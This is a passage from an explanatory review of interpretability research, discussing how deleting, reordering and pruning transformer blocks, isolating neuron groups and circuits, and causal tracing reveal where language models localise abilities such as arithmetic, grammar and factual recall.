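| They run in random order | ↓ |
| They run side by side three times, each round taking the last round's average | Least |

Running the middle blocks in reverse order did less harm than removing them. They must therefore still contribute something useful when their input comes from a different block than usual, which would be hard to explain if every block needed the exact output of the block that normally precedes it.

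Sun and colleagues think this works because the middle blocks share a representation. They compared the stream after different blocks and found high cosine similarity throughout the middle, with clear boundaries near both ends. In Llama-2 13B, which has 40 blocks, the first block stood apart, the next three formed a group, and the last one or two formed another. Some of the similarity is expected because each block adds to a vector that stays mostly unchanged. The boundaries are stronger evidence, and in Llama-2 7B they fall where deleting blocks starts to do serious damage.

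The copying experiment is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle blocks perform different functions, because the model did so badly when those blocks were replaced with copies of the centre one. But their appendix shows that repeating the centre block pushed the stream steadily away from the values that later blocks normally receive, and that the stream's variance rose sharply in the last two blocks. This could ruin the model even if the centre block did nearly the same job as its neighbours.

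Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell fastest under most of these changes. When the middle blocks ran side by side, scores fell gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends more on the order of the blocks, perhaps because some steps happen one after another within a single pass through the model. In their example, a problem about buying three each of shorts, trousers and shoes, the altered model set up the right sums but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50, and gave a total of 192.50 instead of 243.

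That is only one example, and maths problems may be easier to spoil. If some damage raises the chance of a wrong token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of getting a one-token answer right falls only from 99.9% to 99%. For a worked solution of 100 tokens, all of which have to be right, it falls from about 90% to 37%. A long calculation would therefore lose more accuracy than a multiple-choice answer even if the damage had nothing to do with maths.

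The results hold for some models more than others. Performance declined similarly in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights when they lost the same share of their blocks, and Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2 7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in the order of its blocks.

### Pruning up to half the blocks

People who want smaller and faster models have a practical reason to delete blocks. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the run of n neighbouring blocks that changes the stream least. Let xₗ be the stream as it enters block l, at the last token of a text. The distance that a run of n blocks moves it is

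d = (1/π) arccos( (xₗ · xₗ₊ₙ) / (‖xₗ‖ ‖xₗ₊ₙ‖) )

The distance d is 0 if the vector keeps its direction and 0.5 if it turns by a right angle. A cosine similarity of 0.95 gives a distance of about 0.10. Gromov and colleagues averaged d over many texts, deleted the run of blocks with the smallest average, and then usually "healed" the model with a short round of LoRA training on general web text.

The runs of blocks with the smallest distances were mostly deep in the model, just before the final block. Deleting them had almost no effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem solving, until accuracy suddenly fell to the 25% expected from guessing. This happened after 45–55% of the blocks were removed from Llama-2 models (about 40 of the 80 blocks in the largest), 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from Qwen models. The remaining blocks might learn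 during healing to do some of what the deleted blocks did, but moderate pruning did little harm to question answering even without healing.

Those 40 blocks may still contribute to MMLU performance. The healed models' error in predicting ordinary web text rose smoothly as blocks were removed, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A multiple-choice score changes only when a wrong option overtakes the right one. Suppose the right option leads by 3 points and each deletion reduces that lead by 0.2. The model answers correctly through 14 deletions and fails soon afterwards, even though each of those 14 blocks contributed as much to the lead as the block whose removal changed the answer.

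Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag had no flat stretch, and any amount of pruning lowered them. Gromov and colleagues infer that the shallow blocks probably play a critical role in storing and retrieving knowledge, while the deeper ones matter for "higher-level computations" such as mathematical reasoning. GSM8K fits that account, but HellaSwag does so less well, since its questions are mostly about what would plausibly happen next in an everyday scene. Sun and colleagues even use HellaSwag as an example of a task that tolerates rearranged blocks because it doesn't need step-by-step reasoning.

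### A few blocks that matter much more for maths

The best evidence that a block can have its own task comes from Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They zeroed all the attention and MLP weights in one block at a time in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, then tested the models on GSM8K, 500 harder maths problems, and TriviaQA, which asks for facts.

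Qwen's accuracy on maths collapsed when block 23 was removed, and Llama's fell most sharply without blocks 15 and 18. Removing these blocks cut maths accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drop from removing any single block was 10–30%, apart from small exceptions at the ends of the model. Qwen still wrote fluently without block 23. Asked how long someone needs to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages a minute, it chose the right division but got 2,400 minutes instead of 300, then converted that to hours incorrectly.

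The critical blocks also mostly stayed the same after further training. Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the original, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same blocks were critical in nearly all of them, at every level of difficulty. The models seem to have developed this arrangement during their initial training, and later training for better reasoning left it largely in place.

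This is good evidence of specialisation, but the comparison between maths and trivia isn't quite fair, because the marking makes maths easier to fail. To score on a maths problem, a model has to reach the correct final number, often after several lines of working. On TriviaQA, it scores if the right name appears anywhere in its response. The prompt format can't explain the whole difference, since the original Llama model got the prompt "Let's think step by step" for both maths and trivia.

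It is also unclear how broad the specialisation is. The mistakes that Nepal and colleagues print are arithmetic errors, like the one from Llama-2 above, so the blocks might be needed for accurate calculation and much less for reasoning in general. A long logic puzzle without numbers would help to separate the two. So would finding a block whose removal harms trivia but spares maths, since without one the result is only a single dissociation.

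To investigate why these blocks matter, Nepal and colleagues grouped the tokens of a long prompt into clusters after each block. On maths, the clusters differed most from those after the first block at roughly the depth of the critical blocks, between blocks 20 and 25 in Qwen and between 13 and 18 in Llama. On trivia, the clusters hardly changed. They suggest that the critical blocks relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. They call the analysis exploratory, and it used only one prompt per task.

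### How the scoring method changes which blocks look important

The scoring method can change which blocks appear to matter, even when the model and questions stay the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted blocks from Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the altered models on MMLU in several ways. In likelihood scoring, the option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer, whereas in generation scoring the model has to write out its answer.

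When Llama was tested on MMLU with blocks removed, only the earliest blocks mattered much under likelihood scoring. Under generation scoring, removing middle or deep blocks also lowered accuracy substantially. The scoring method therefore affects whether Llama appears to answer MMLU questions with its first few blocks or with nearly all of them.

Their other experiments show the same split. On HellaSwag, scored by likelihood, deleting an early block from Llama-3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while deleting later ones made almost no difference. On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test with the same scoring, no deletion lowered accuracy by more than about 8 points. But on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B had to write out its solutions, removing block 6, 23 or 35 could lower accuracy by more than 50 points. The tests also differ in difficulty and in how far a score can fall before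 it reaches the level of guessing, so the scoring method explains only part of this gap. The MMLU comparison is cleaner because the questions stay the same.

One explanation is that the two methods measure different abilities. To pick an option, a model has to get one comparison right. To write an answer, it has to produce a run of good tokens, keep track of what it has already written, put the answer where the marking program can detect it, and stop. A late block might matter for any of these without contributing to the knowledge that MMLU is supposed to test. Song and colleagues say that generation more faithfully reflects how much a model depends on its depth. That seems right for someone who plans to use the pruned model, but it's less clear for someone who wants to know where knowledge is located.

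This is a problem for locatability, which requires different measurements to agree, because even deletion alone gives different answers depending on how the researcher scores the test. One could keep the claim by defining tasks more narrowly, counting "recognising the right answer to a history question" and "writing it down" as two tasks with different blocks. But someone who wants to improve a model's knowledge of history would then have to choose which of the two to target before looking for a block.

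Two studies agree better when they use the same model and benchmark. Nepal and colleagues found the critical blocks for Llama-3.1 8B on GSM8K in the middle of the model. Song and colleagues, using generation scoring, also found large performance drops there. However, Song and colleagues describe the model's reasoning as highly sensitive to "middle and deep" blocks in one part of their paper and to "shallow and middle" blocks in another. Their abstract says that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, which is a stronger claim about depth than the Llama results support.

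### Why deletion can mislead in both directions

Later blocks may make up for a missing one, much as backup attention heads do for a missing head. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can hide a block's role. Suppose block A adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later block B adds 2, for a total of 12. When A is removed, the answer is still weak in the stream that reaches B, and B adds 8 instead of 2. The total falls by only 4, from 12 to 8, so A appears to contribute 4 rather than 10.

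Deleting the blocks together would reveal the problem. In this example, deleting A alone lowers the score by 4 points, deleting B alone lowers it by 2, and deleting both lowers it by 12. Most studies that look for important blocks delete one at a time. Nepal and colleagues, for instance, leave interactions between several blocks to future work. Their finding that factual recall has no critical blocks could therefore mean that many blocks each contribute a little, or that a few contribute most of it and other blocks can take over when one is deleted.

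Redundancy looks similar to self-repair, but no block has to change what it does. If A and B each add enough to secure the right answer, either one can be removed without harm. Lad and colleagues mention both redundancy and self-repair as possible reasons why the second half of their models tolerated deletions so well. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare what the later blocks add to the answer with and without the missing block, because in self-repair they add more when it is gone.

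The opposite error comes from unfamiliar input. Gromov and colleagues write out what happens when block l − 1 disappears. The next block then computes

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ₋₁ + fₗ(xₗ₋₁)

where fₗ(x) is what block l adds when it receives x. The sum lacks the contribution of the missing block, as the researcher intended. But fₗ now also works on xₗ₋₁, although during training it only ever received xₗ. Its output may be wrong for that reason alone, and the error passes to every block after it.

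The first block is probably the clearest example of a block whose deletion ruins performance on every task but reveals little about what it contributes to any one of them. Lad and colleagues think of it as an extension of the initial token vectors, because it converts them into the form that the rest of the model uses. Without it, every later block receives input unlike anything it received in training.

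Testing a second task helps guard against this error. If removing block 23 had scrambled the stream for all later blocks, Qwen should have become less fluent and worse at trivia as well as maths. Its fluency and trivia recall mostly survived, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the whole effect. It could still explain part of it, if later blocks need a more exact input for calculation than for recalling a name. Nepal and colleagues only set weights to zero. Replacing the block's output with its average over many texts would be a useful check, because it would keep the stream closer to normal.

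Brief retraining is another way to repair the mismatch. Sun and colleagues skipped different numbers of blocks in Llama-2 7B, then trained the rest of the model on ARC questions. Training improved performance when fewer than 30% of the blocks were skipped and worsened it beyond that. But a recovery is hard to interpret, because the remaining blocks may have either adjusted to their new input or learned to do what the skipped blocks did.

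### Specialisation by stage or by task

Blocks at different depths aren't interchangeable. Lad and colleagues propose that the blocks differ by stage of processing, with four stages that every text passes through, whatever the task.

| Stage | Where | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | First few blocks | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention mostly goes to nearby tokens, and deletion does great harm |
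| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Work out meaning in context | Probes for word meaning do best here, but the next token is still undecided |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn meaning into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last few blocks | Rule out unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens take over |

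They looked for signs of these stages in 16 models from five families. One method was to multiply the stream by the model's final matrix after each block, as if the remaining blocks didn't exist. This gave very uncertain predictions in the first half of a model and steadily more definite ones from about the middle onwards. Probes could already recover facts about meaning in the first half, so a lack of information there doesn't explain the change.

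Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked near the middle of the models, which fits the second stage. The result is fairly weak in itself, because the plotted accuracies lie between about 50% and 65%, and guessing gives 50%.

The intervention experiments are more convincing. Repeating a group of five blocks from the second half of a model made its predictions more confident than repeating earlier blocks did, as one would expect if late blocks sharpen an existing prediction. Repeating blocks at 80–90% of the model's depth also improved some benchmark scores.

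They also examined what swapped blocks wrote to the residual stream in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Around the second stage, an MLP moved one place earlier wrote something similar to what the MLP it replaced would have written. In the third stage, swapped MLPs kept writing their own content, which had little in common with their neighbours' output. So the functions of blocks seem to overlap more in the first half of the model than in the second, where blocks seem more specialised.

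The boundaries between stages are approximate. Lad and colleagues say that several stages may be active within one block, and that the pattern is an average over many tokens, so individual tokens may follow different routes. The largest model they studied has 6.9 billion weights, and their account may need changes for much larger models.

The stages can also explain many of the differences between tasks. Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on looking up a value in a list of pairs. Deleting one of the first few blocks lowered its score by up to 80 percentage points, while deleting any later block had almost no effect. On GSM8K, a maths test, the same model also needed its middle blocks. One would expect this from a series of stages, since all tasks need the early blocks and tasks that take more processing also need more of the later ones. If blocks had separate tasks, some middle or late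 blocks should also matter for looking things up but not for maths. LLaMA-1 7B, an older and weaker model, might have such blocks, since it did worse on the lookup test without block 8 or 10, but Song and colleagues don't report how those deletions affected its maths.

The critical blocks for maths are the main evidence against a purely stage-based account. Block 23 in Qwen matters far more for maths than its neighbours do, and gradual stages wouldn't predict such a narrow peak. But these blocks don't show that transformer blocks generally specialise by task. They lie at different depths in Qwen and Llama, researchers have compared maths with only one other kind of task, and nobody has found a similar block for trivia or everyday reasoning.

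Present evidence suggests that bands of blocks specialise mainly by stage of processing, and that a few single blocks are unusually important for maths in particular models. The evidence for stages doesn't support treating a band as the place where one task happens, because other tasks pass through the same band. Specialisation by task is still possible within a block, since each block's many attention heads and thousands of neurons could serve different tasks even when the block as a whole serves nearly all of them.

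## Functional groups of neurons and attention heads that cut across blocks

A block in Mistral 7B has 14,336 MLP neurons and 32 attention heads. Several research teams have looked for specialisation among such neurons and heads and found groups with distinct functions, but most of these groups span many blocks.

### Neurons that form functional experts

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied T5, an ordinary transformer, and Switch Transformer. Switch Transformer is similar to T5, but each of its even-numbered blocks has 16 complete MLPs, called experts, instead of one. This gives it many more weights, but it sends each token to only one expert in each of these blocks.

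They first measured how well each neuron distinguished two classes of text. They used 576 tests: 529 on the meaning of an ambiguous word, 39 on whether a factual statement was true, and 8 on language tasks such as judging sentiment. In each block, they counted the top 1% of neurons on a test as specialised for it. Neurons that scored well on one test often scored well on others of the same kind, though some scored well on both facts and tasks.

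Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these neurons cluster. T5 has no built-in experts, so they divided each MLP's neurons into 16 groups of related neurons, without changing what the model computes. They called a group a functional expert if it had far more specialised neurons than expected by chance.

| Neurons of T5 | Experts for word meaning | Experts for facts | Experts for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
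| Untrained model, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained model, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained model, groups of related neurons | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

The evidence for grouping is strongest for tasks, where the share of functional experts rises from 0.7% with random groups to 12.0% with groups of related neurons. For word meaning, random groups do nearly as well because the tests overlap. A neuron that is good at many of them counts many times, so a random group needs only a few such neurons to pass the threshold.

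To test whether the experts matter, Zhang and colleagues added noise to neurons in T5's last four blocks, this time with 96 experts per block. They ranked the experts on four datasets and disturbed the highest-ranked ones. Disturbing 10% of the experts in those blocks, or about 3% of all experts in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to chance level. Once the share passed 6%, disturbing experts did more harm than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons, so they conclude that neurons within an expert work together. A comparison with randomly chosen experts would have made this conclusion more convincing, since noise in any whole group might do more damage than noise in scattered neurons.

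Accuracy also fell on five datasets that weren't used in the ranking. The experts therefore matter for more than the four original datasets, but this is evidence against their being separable by task. The experiment doesn't show whether T5 could still tell word meanings apart or recognise true statements.

The effect was much smaller in Switch Transformer. The model averaged 74.5 over seven tasks when its last four blocks could use only the functional experts for a task, 72.8 when they could use only an equal number of other experts, and 73.2 with no restriction. The restricted models also had further training on each task, so the other experts may have gained abilities they initially lacked.

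Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch to see when this structure appears. The ranking of experts on each test had largely settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of single neurons took until about 75%. Averaging over many neurons would make an expert's score steadier anyway, but the rankings of random groups of the same size settled more slowly. So the models seem to develop a coarse division of labour first and refine the neurons within it later. For T5, however, the researchers took the groups from the finished model and traced them back through training, so the results would miss groups that formed early and later broke up.

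Each of these experts lies within one block because the method groups neurons one block at a time, but the functions themselves are spread across several blocks. The best neurons for word meaning and facts were about equally good at every depth, and only the best neurons for tasks were better in later blocks.

### Removing the neurons for one kind of text

Showing that a model's abilities are separable requires checking whether removing the neurons behind one ability damages others. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, ran this check on Mistral 7B. For each of 19 kinds of text, such as biology or computer code, they compared how active each MLP neuron was on that text and on a broad mixture of texts. They then removed the neurons that stood out most in this comparison until the model's accuracy in predicting the next token of the chosen text had fallen by about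 20%. On average, this required removing 3.4% of the neurons.

Some groups of neurons were nearly separable. Without its biology neurons, the model kept 78% of its accuracy on biology, 96% on chemistry, 98% on physics and all of it on code. Other groups overlapped, sometimes unevenly. Removing the neurons for Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer sites, reduced accuracy on GitHub code to 79%, almost as low as on Stack Exchange itself (77%), but removing the GitHub neurons reduced accuracy on Stack Exchange only to 88%.

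The oddest case was a set of philosophy papers. Removing the neurons that stood out on these papers reduced accuracy on them to 78%, but reduced accuracy on records of the European Parliament to 44%. Removing the neurons that stood out on the parliamentary records left accuracy on the philosophy papers at 98%. The first group of neurons must therefore do something that matters even more for the parliamentary records, so "philosophy neurons" would be a misleading label.

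Pochinkov and colleagues also tested the altered models on MMLU questions, sorted by subject. Removing the neurons for medical research articles cut the score on professional medicine to 65% of its original value. But removing the code neurons raised the score on abstract algebra to 118%, which suggests that scores on single subjects are noisy.

These experiments only partly disabled each ability. In a separate test on an image classifier, when Pochinkov and colleagues removed enough neurons to cut accuracy on one class of images by 80%, the damage became much less selective. They suspect that the attention parts, which they left intact, still passed on a strong signal. If so, completely disabling an ability by removing MLP neurons requires removing many that other abilities need. A set of neurons may look like a module only when the damage is mild.

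### Why the untrained model matters

Pochinkov and colleagues repeated their neuron selection on a version of Mistral with random weights, which can't do anything useful. The neurons selected for different texts still overlapped in a pattern similar to that in the trained model. Training reduced most of the extreme overlaps, roughly in proportion to how different the texts were. For related texts, such as medical abstracts and full medical articles, the overlap stayed about the same or increased.

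An untrained network can show such a pattern because it still performs a fixed calculation on its input. Two medical texts share many words, and the shared words produce the same starting vectors, which activate the same randomly initialized neurons. Suppose the neurons for two kinds of medical text overlap by 50% in a trained model and by 40% in an untrained one. Most of the overlap then existed before training, so the 50% figure alone is not good evidence that the model learned a medical module.

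Comparing against an untrained model matters less in removal experiments, because an untrained model has no ability to lose. If removing 3% of the neurons makes a trained model much worse at biology, those neurons matter for biology in that model. But shared vocabulary could still help explain why removing the same neurons lowers performance in two subjects.

In T5, by contrast, specialised neurons in the untrained model overlapped only about as much as chance predicts. The difference may come from how the two studies chose neurons. Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons that could separate two closely matched classes, such as sentences that use the same word in two senses. Pochinkov and colleagues looked for neurons that were unusually active on a whole kind of text, and vocabulary alone is a good clue to the kind of text. They used only one set of random weights, so the size of the effect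 is uncertain.

An even better baseline is a trained model that has learned word meanings but can't do the tasks. Han and colleagues found separate neurons for language and for formal, social and physical reasoning in large models. They also ran their analysis on GPT-2, which did no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. If the groups reflected only the subject matter of the prompts, GPT-2 should have shown all four. Its language neurons were separate from the rest, but it had no separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning. This supports the view that the neurons in the larger models do some of the reasoning. However, GPT-2 is also older and far smaller than those models, which have 24 to 123 billion weights, so its inability to do the tasks may not be the only reason for the different result.

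### A language network borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to 18 models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 made-up words, then selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the lists.

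A unit here is one number in the residual stream as it leaves a block. A model with 32 blocks and a stream of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains 1,310. The researchers removed these units from ten models and, for comparison, separately removed three random sets of the same size. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding for five of the models.

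| Model | Intact | Without top 1% of language units | Without 1% of units at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |

In Gemma-2B, removing just 46 language units lowered the average to 45.4. The matched control makes this good evidence that the test finds important units, but the control matches only the number of units. Some units in a residual stream usually have much larger values than others, and removing one of those might break a model whatever the unit's function. A stricter control would remove random units whose values are typically of similar size.

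The units are also weak evidence of which blocks perform the computation, since a language unit in the residual stream after block 20 may reflect something that block 5 added.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also did not find a language module in the sense used here. They acknowledge that a model without the units they identified can't understand its input, so it fails at every task presented in words. In people, damage to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact, but a language model receives even arithmetic problems as text.

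Han and colleagues found that language was much more separable. Disabling the most important neurons for one language task cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. Their method probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Both use the term "language" for what they found, but Han and colleagues compared pairs of well-formed prompts such as "the key is" and "the keys are", which isolates neurons that track a grammatical detail. The other study compared sentences with non-words, which also picks up whatever a model needs to process ordinary words at all.

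The brain-inspired tests were less reliable for other abilities. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard sums with easy ones. Removing the selected units from Phi-3.5-Mini lowered its score on a maths benchmark from 40.3 to 32.1, while removing random units raised it slightly to 41.6. But in Qwen2.5-3B, removing either the selected units or random ones lowered the score from 48.8 to about 39.5.

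Removing the units selected for reasoning about other people's beliefs sometimes hurt performance less than removing random units. The test selected these units by contrasting ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. Removing them lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 82% to 77%, while removing random units lowered it to 47%. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in three of ten models and for social inference in four. Twenty stories may be too few to find the right units, so the failures don't show that those models lack them.

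### Heads, circuits and conflicting measurements

Attention heads can also have narrow roles. Examples include the Pythia heads that favour a memorised capital or the one in the prompt. Earlier researchers found heads that follow particular grammatical relations or continue repeated patterns. But a head usually works with other heads and MLPs, often in different blocks. Researchers call such a set of components and the connections between them a circuit.

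Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the circuits behind ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as subject-verb agreement, and five required abilities such as reasoning or factual knowledge. A circuit typically contains no more than 5% of the model. To check a circuit, the researchers run the model on a normal prompt but replace everything outside the circuit with values from an altered prompt. If the circuit is complete, the model should behave as it did before.

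The circuits for form overlapped little with those for reasoning and facts, as one would expect if a model had a separate language module, but they also overlapped little with one another. Yet when Hanna and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, circuits for form did better on other tasks about form than on reasoning or facts. Perhaps circuits for form share only a few connections, but those connections matter a great deal, which a count would miss.

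Whether a model has one language module therefore depends on how one measures similarity. Similarly, most models seem to contain some neurons specific to a language, but the choice of measure affects which language appears to have them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) located neurons for Chinese and English in 17 models by multiplying activations by gradients. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons had no clear selective effect in 12 of them. With a different measure of importance, the asymmetry between the two languages reversed.

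Finding the same units every time is also not enough to show that a task is located in them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the top 1% of units for each of 67 grammatical phenomena and tested whether new sentences yielded the same ones. Removing these units generally reduced performance more than removing a random 1%, with drops of 21% in Gemma, 13% in Mistral and less in other models. But the phenomena with the most consistent units were not those where removal did the most damage.

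### Finding modules without choosing the tasks first

All these studies began with tasks or kinds of text that the researchers had chosen, but a model's functions might not match those categories. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PCGU, tried to identify the neurons and their functions at the same time in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. They used a varied set of instructions and three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights.

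Their method starts with a table that has a row for every MLP neuron in the model and a column for every text. Each entry is the neuron's average activation on that text, ignoring sign and rescaled so that all neurons are comparable. A positive entry means the neuron is more active on that text than usual. Because the rows come from every block, a module can include neurons from anywhere in the model.

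The researcher chooses a number of modules, K. The method then divides both the neurons and the texts into K sets and pairs them up, with every neuron and every text in exactly one module. It scores a division by multiplying two quantities:

ξ = average entry for neurons and texts in the same module

B = K / Σ (1 / (|Uₖ| |Sₖ|))

|Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k, and the sum runs over all K modules. The first quantity rewards modules whose neurons are unusually active on their own texts. The second penalises very small modules, which could have high activations despite containing very little.

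Take an invented model with four neurons and four texts:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Poem 1 | Poem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron a | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron b | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron c | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron d | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the first attempt puts neuron a with the maths texts and the other three neurons with the poems. Of the eight entries inside these modules, six are 1 and two are −1, so ξ is 4/8 = 0.5. The modules have 1 × 2 and 3 × 2 entries, so B is 2/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3, and the score is 1.5. Moving neuron b to the maths module raises ξ to 1, B to 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4, and the score to 4.

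The algorithm makes such moves one at a time. It starts from a rough clustering, assigns each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score, then does the same for the texts. It repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes module. The resulting division isn't guaranteed to be the best possible, but it scored higher than those from five standard clustering methods in all three models, for every K that Yu and colleagues tried.

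With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, each module's neurons were much more active on that module's texts than on the others. Yu and colleagues named the modules by having a language model summarise texts that strongly activated them. The names included algorithmic programming, mathematics and writing.

They also counted how many neurons from each of five modules in the 3-billion-parameter model lie in each block. The modules extended over many blocks, but the one for information retrieval lay mainly in the lower blocks, while the one for maths and code reached deeper. These counts show where the neurons most active on retrieval texts are. They don't establish Yu and colleagues' claim that retrieval "requires only lower-layer processing", because other neurons might be just as necessary. Removing each module and testing the model on several tasks would show whether they are.

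### Are the modules found or imposed?

The modules depend on K, the number of modules the researcher chooses. With ten modules, the 3-billion-parameter model had one for algorithmic programming. With 20, it had separate modules for code analysis and debugging and for software and systems programming. The writing module also split into creative, formal and professional writing.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy, in which a larger K reveals finer divisions within the same broad functions, and note that programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every K they examined. These recurring modules do suggest some structure in the activations, but any clustering method tends to split large groups when asked for more of them. For example, sorting a country's towns by location into 10 groups and then into 20 would produce smaller regions that mostly fit inside the original ones,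 even if the towns were spread evenly with no natural boundaries.

The score can't be used to identify the right K either. If all modules are the same size, B equals the number of entries in the whole table divided by K², so going from five modules to 20 makes B 16 times smaller. In the 7-billion-parameter model, B fell by a factor of 16.3, and the total score fell from 64.6 million to 9.0 million even though ξ more than doubled. Among the values tried, the score is therefore highest for the smallest K, mostly because B shrinks as K grows.

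Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a text's category from the average activation of each module. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 60% with five modules to 75% with ten and 82% with 15, then stayed at 82% with 20. So about 15 modules capture most of what this method can extract about these categories. That number depends on the labels and texts as well as the model, and accuracy might level off at a different number of modules with other texts.

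Some features of the modules come from the method. The modules don't overlap because each neuron can belong to only one, and they are probably similar in size because B rewards balance. If a model actually has one large set of general-purpose neurons and many small specialised sets, the method would tend to break up the large set or merge the small ones. Yu and colleagues describe the one-module rule as a simplification that captures a neuron's main function, and say that researchers can look for its other functions afterwards.

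Running the method on an untrained Qwen would help show what the model contributes, since shared vocabulary could produce programming and writing groups even without training. Running it on two separate collections of texts would also help. If most neurons were grouped with the same neurons both times, the groups would be more likely to come from the model than from the texts.

### What remains of the claim about blocks

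These results make it more plausible that models have specialised parts, but they are evidence against treating the block as the natural unit of specialisation. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons important for grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, in a model with 32 blocks. Disabling them changed the category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for disabling the same number of random neurons in each block.

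Those neurons are scattered across the model. If they were spread evenly, each block would have about 163, or 1.1% of its MLP neurons. Training one block to change the model's grammar would then reach only 3% of the grammar neurons, and almost 99% of the MLP neurons it altered would have other roles. The real distribution is probably uneven, so some blocks would be better choices to train than others.

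Neurons' functions still vary with depth. The neurons in T5 that were best at tasks lay in later blocks, and Han and colleagues found that only language neurons were common in the early blocks of their models. This fits the view that blocks specialise by stage of processing. But choosing a band of middle or late blocks would not separate social reasoning from maths, because the neurons for both lie there.

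The unusual blocks for maths, such as block 23 in Qwen-2.5 7B, could contain an especially high concentration of a group of maths neurons and heads that spans many blocks, or one component that the rest of the group depends on. Researchers could investigate by removing only the block's maths neurons and heads in one run, and everything else in the block in another. If the first removal ruined arithmetic and the second left it mostly intact, the specialised part would be a small set of components inside block 23, and training the whole block would change more than necessary.

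## Whether knowing where a fact is stored tells you where to edit it

If a model's maths neurons did turn out to lie mostly in block 23, choosing to train that block to improve the model's arithmetic would assume that the best place to change a behaviour is the place that produces it. Researchers have examined this assumption most closely for simple facts, such as which city a landmark is in, because it is easy to check whether an edit to a fact has worked.

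### How causal tracing locates a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one method for locating a fact in a model and another for editing it there. The locating method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the model.

In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save its internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the starting vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model probably no longer answers "Seattle". In the third, they add the noise again but restore one saved vector, at one token and after one block, and let the model continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information about where the Space Needle is.

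The effect of a vector is the probability of the right answer with the vector restored, minus the probability with noise alone. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90 in the first run, 0.10 in the second and 0.50 in the third, the vector has an effect of 0.40, which is half the drop caused by the noise.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject after block 15, could bring back 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, also worked, as expected. The earlier location was a new finding, and it suggests that the model has already looked up facts about the Space Needle by the time it finishes processing the name.

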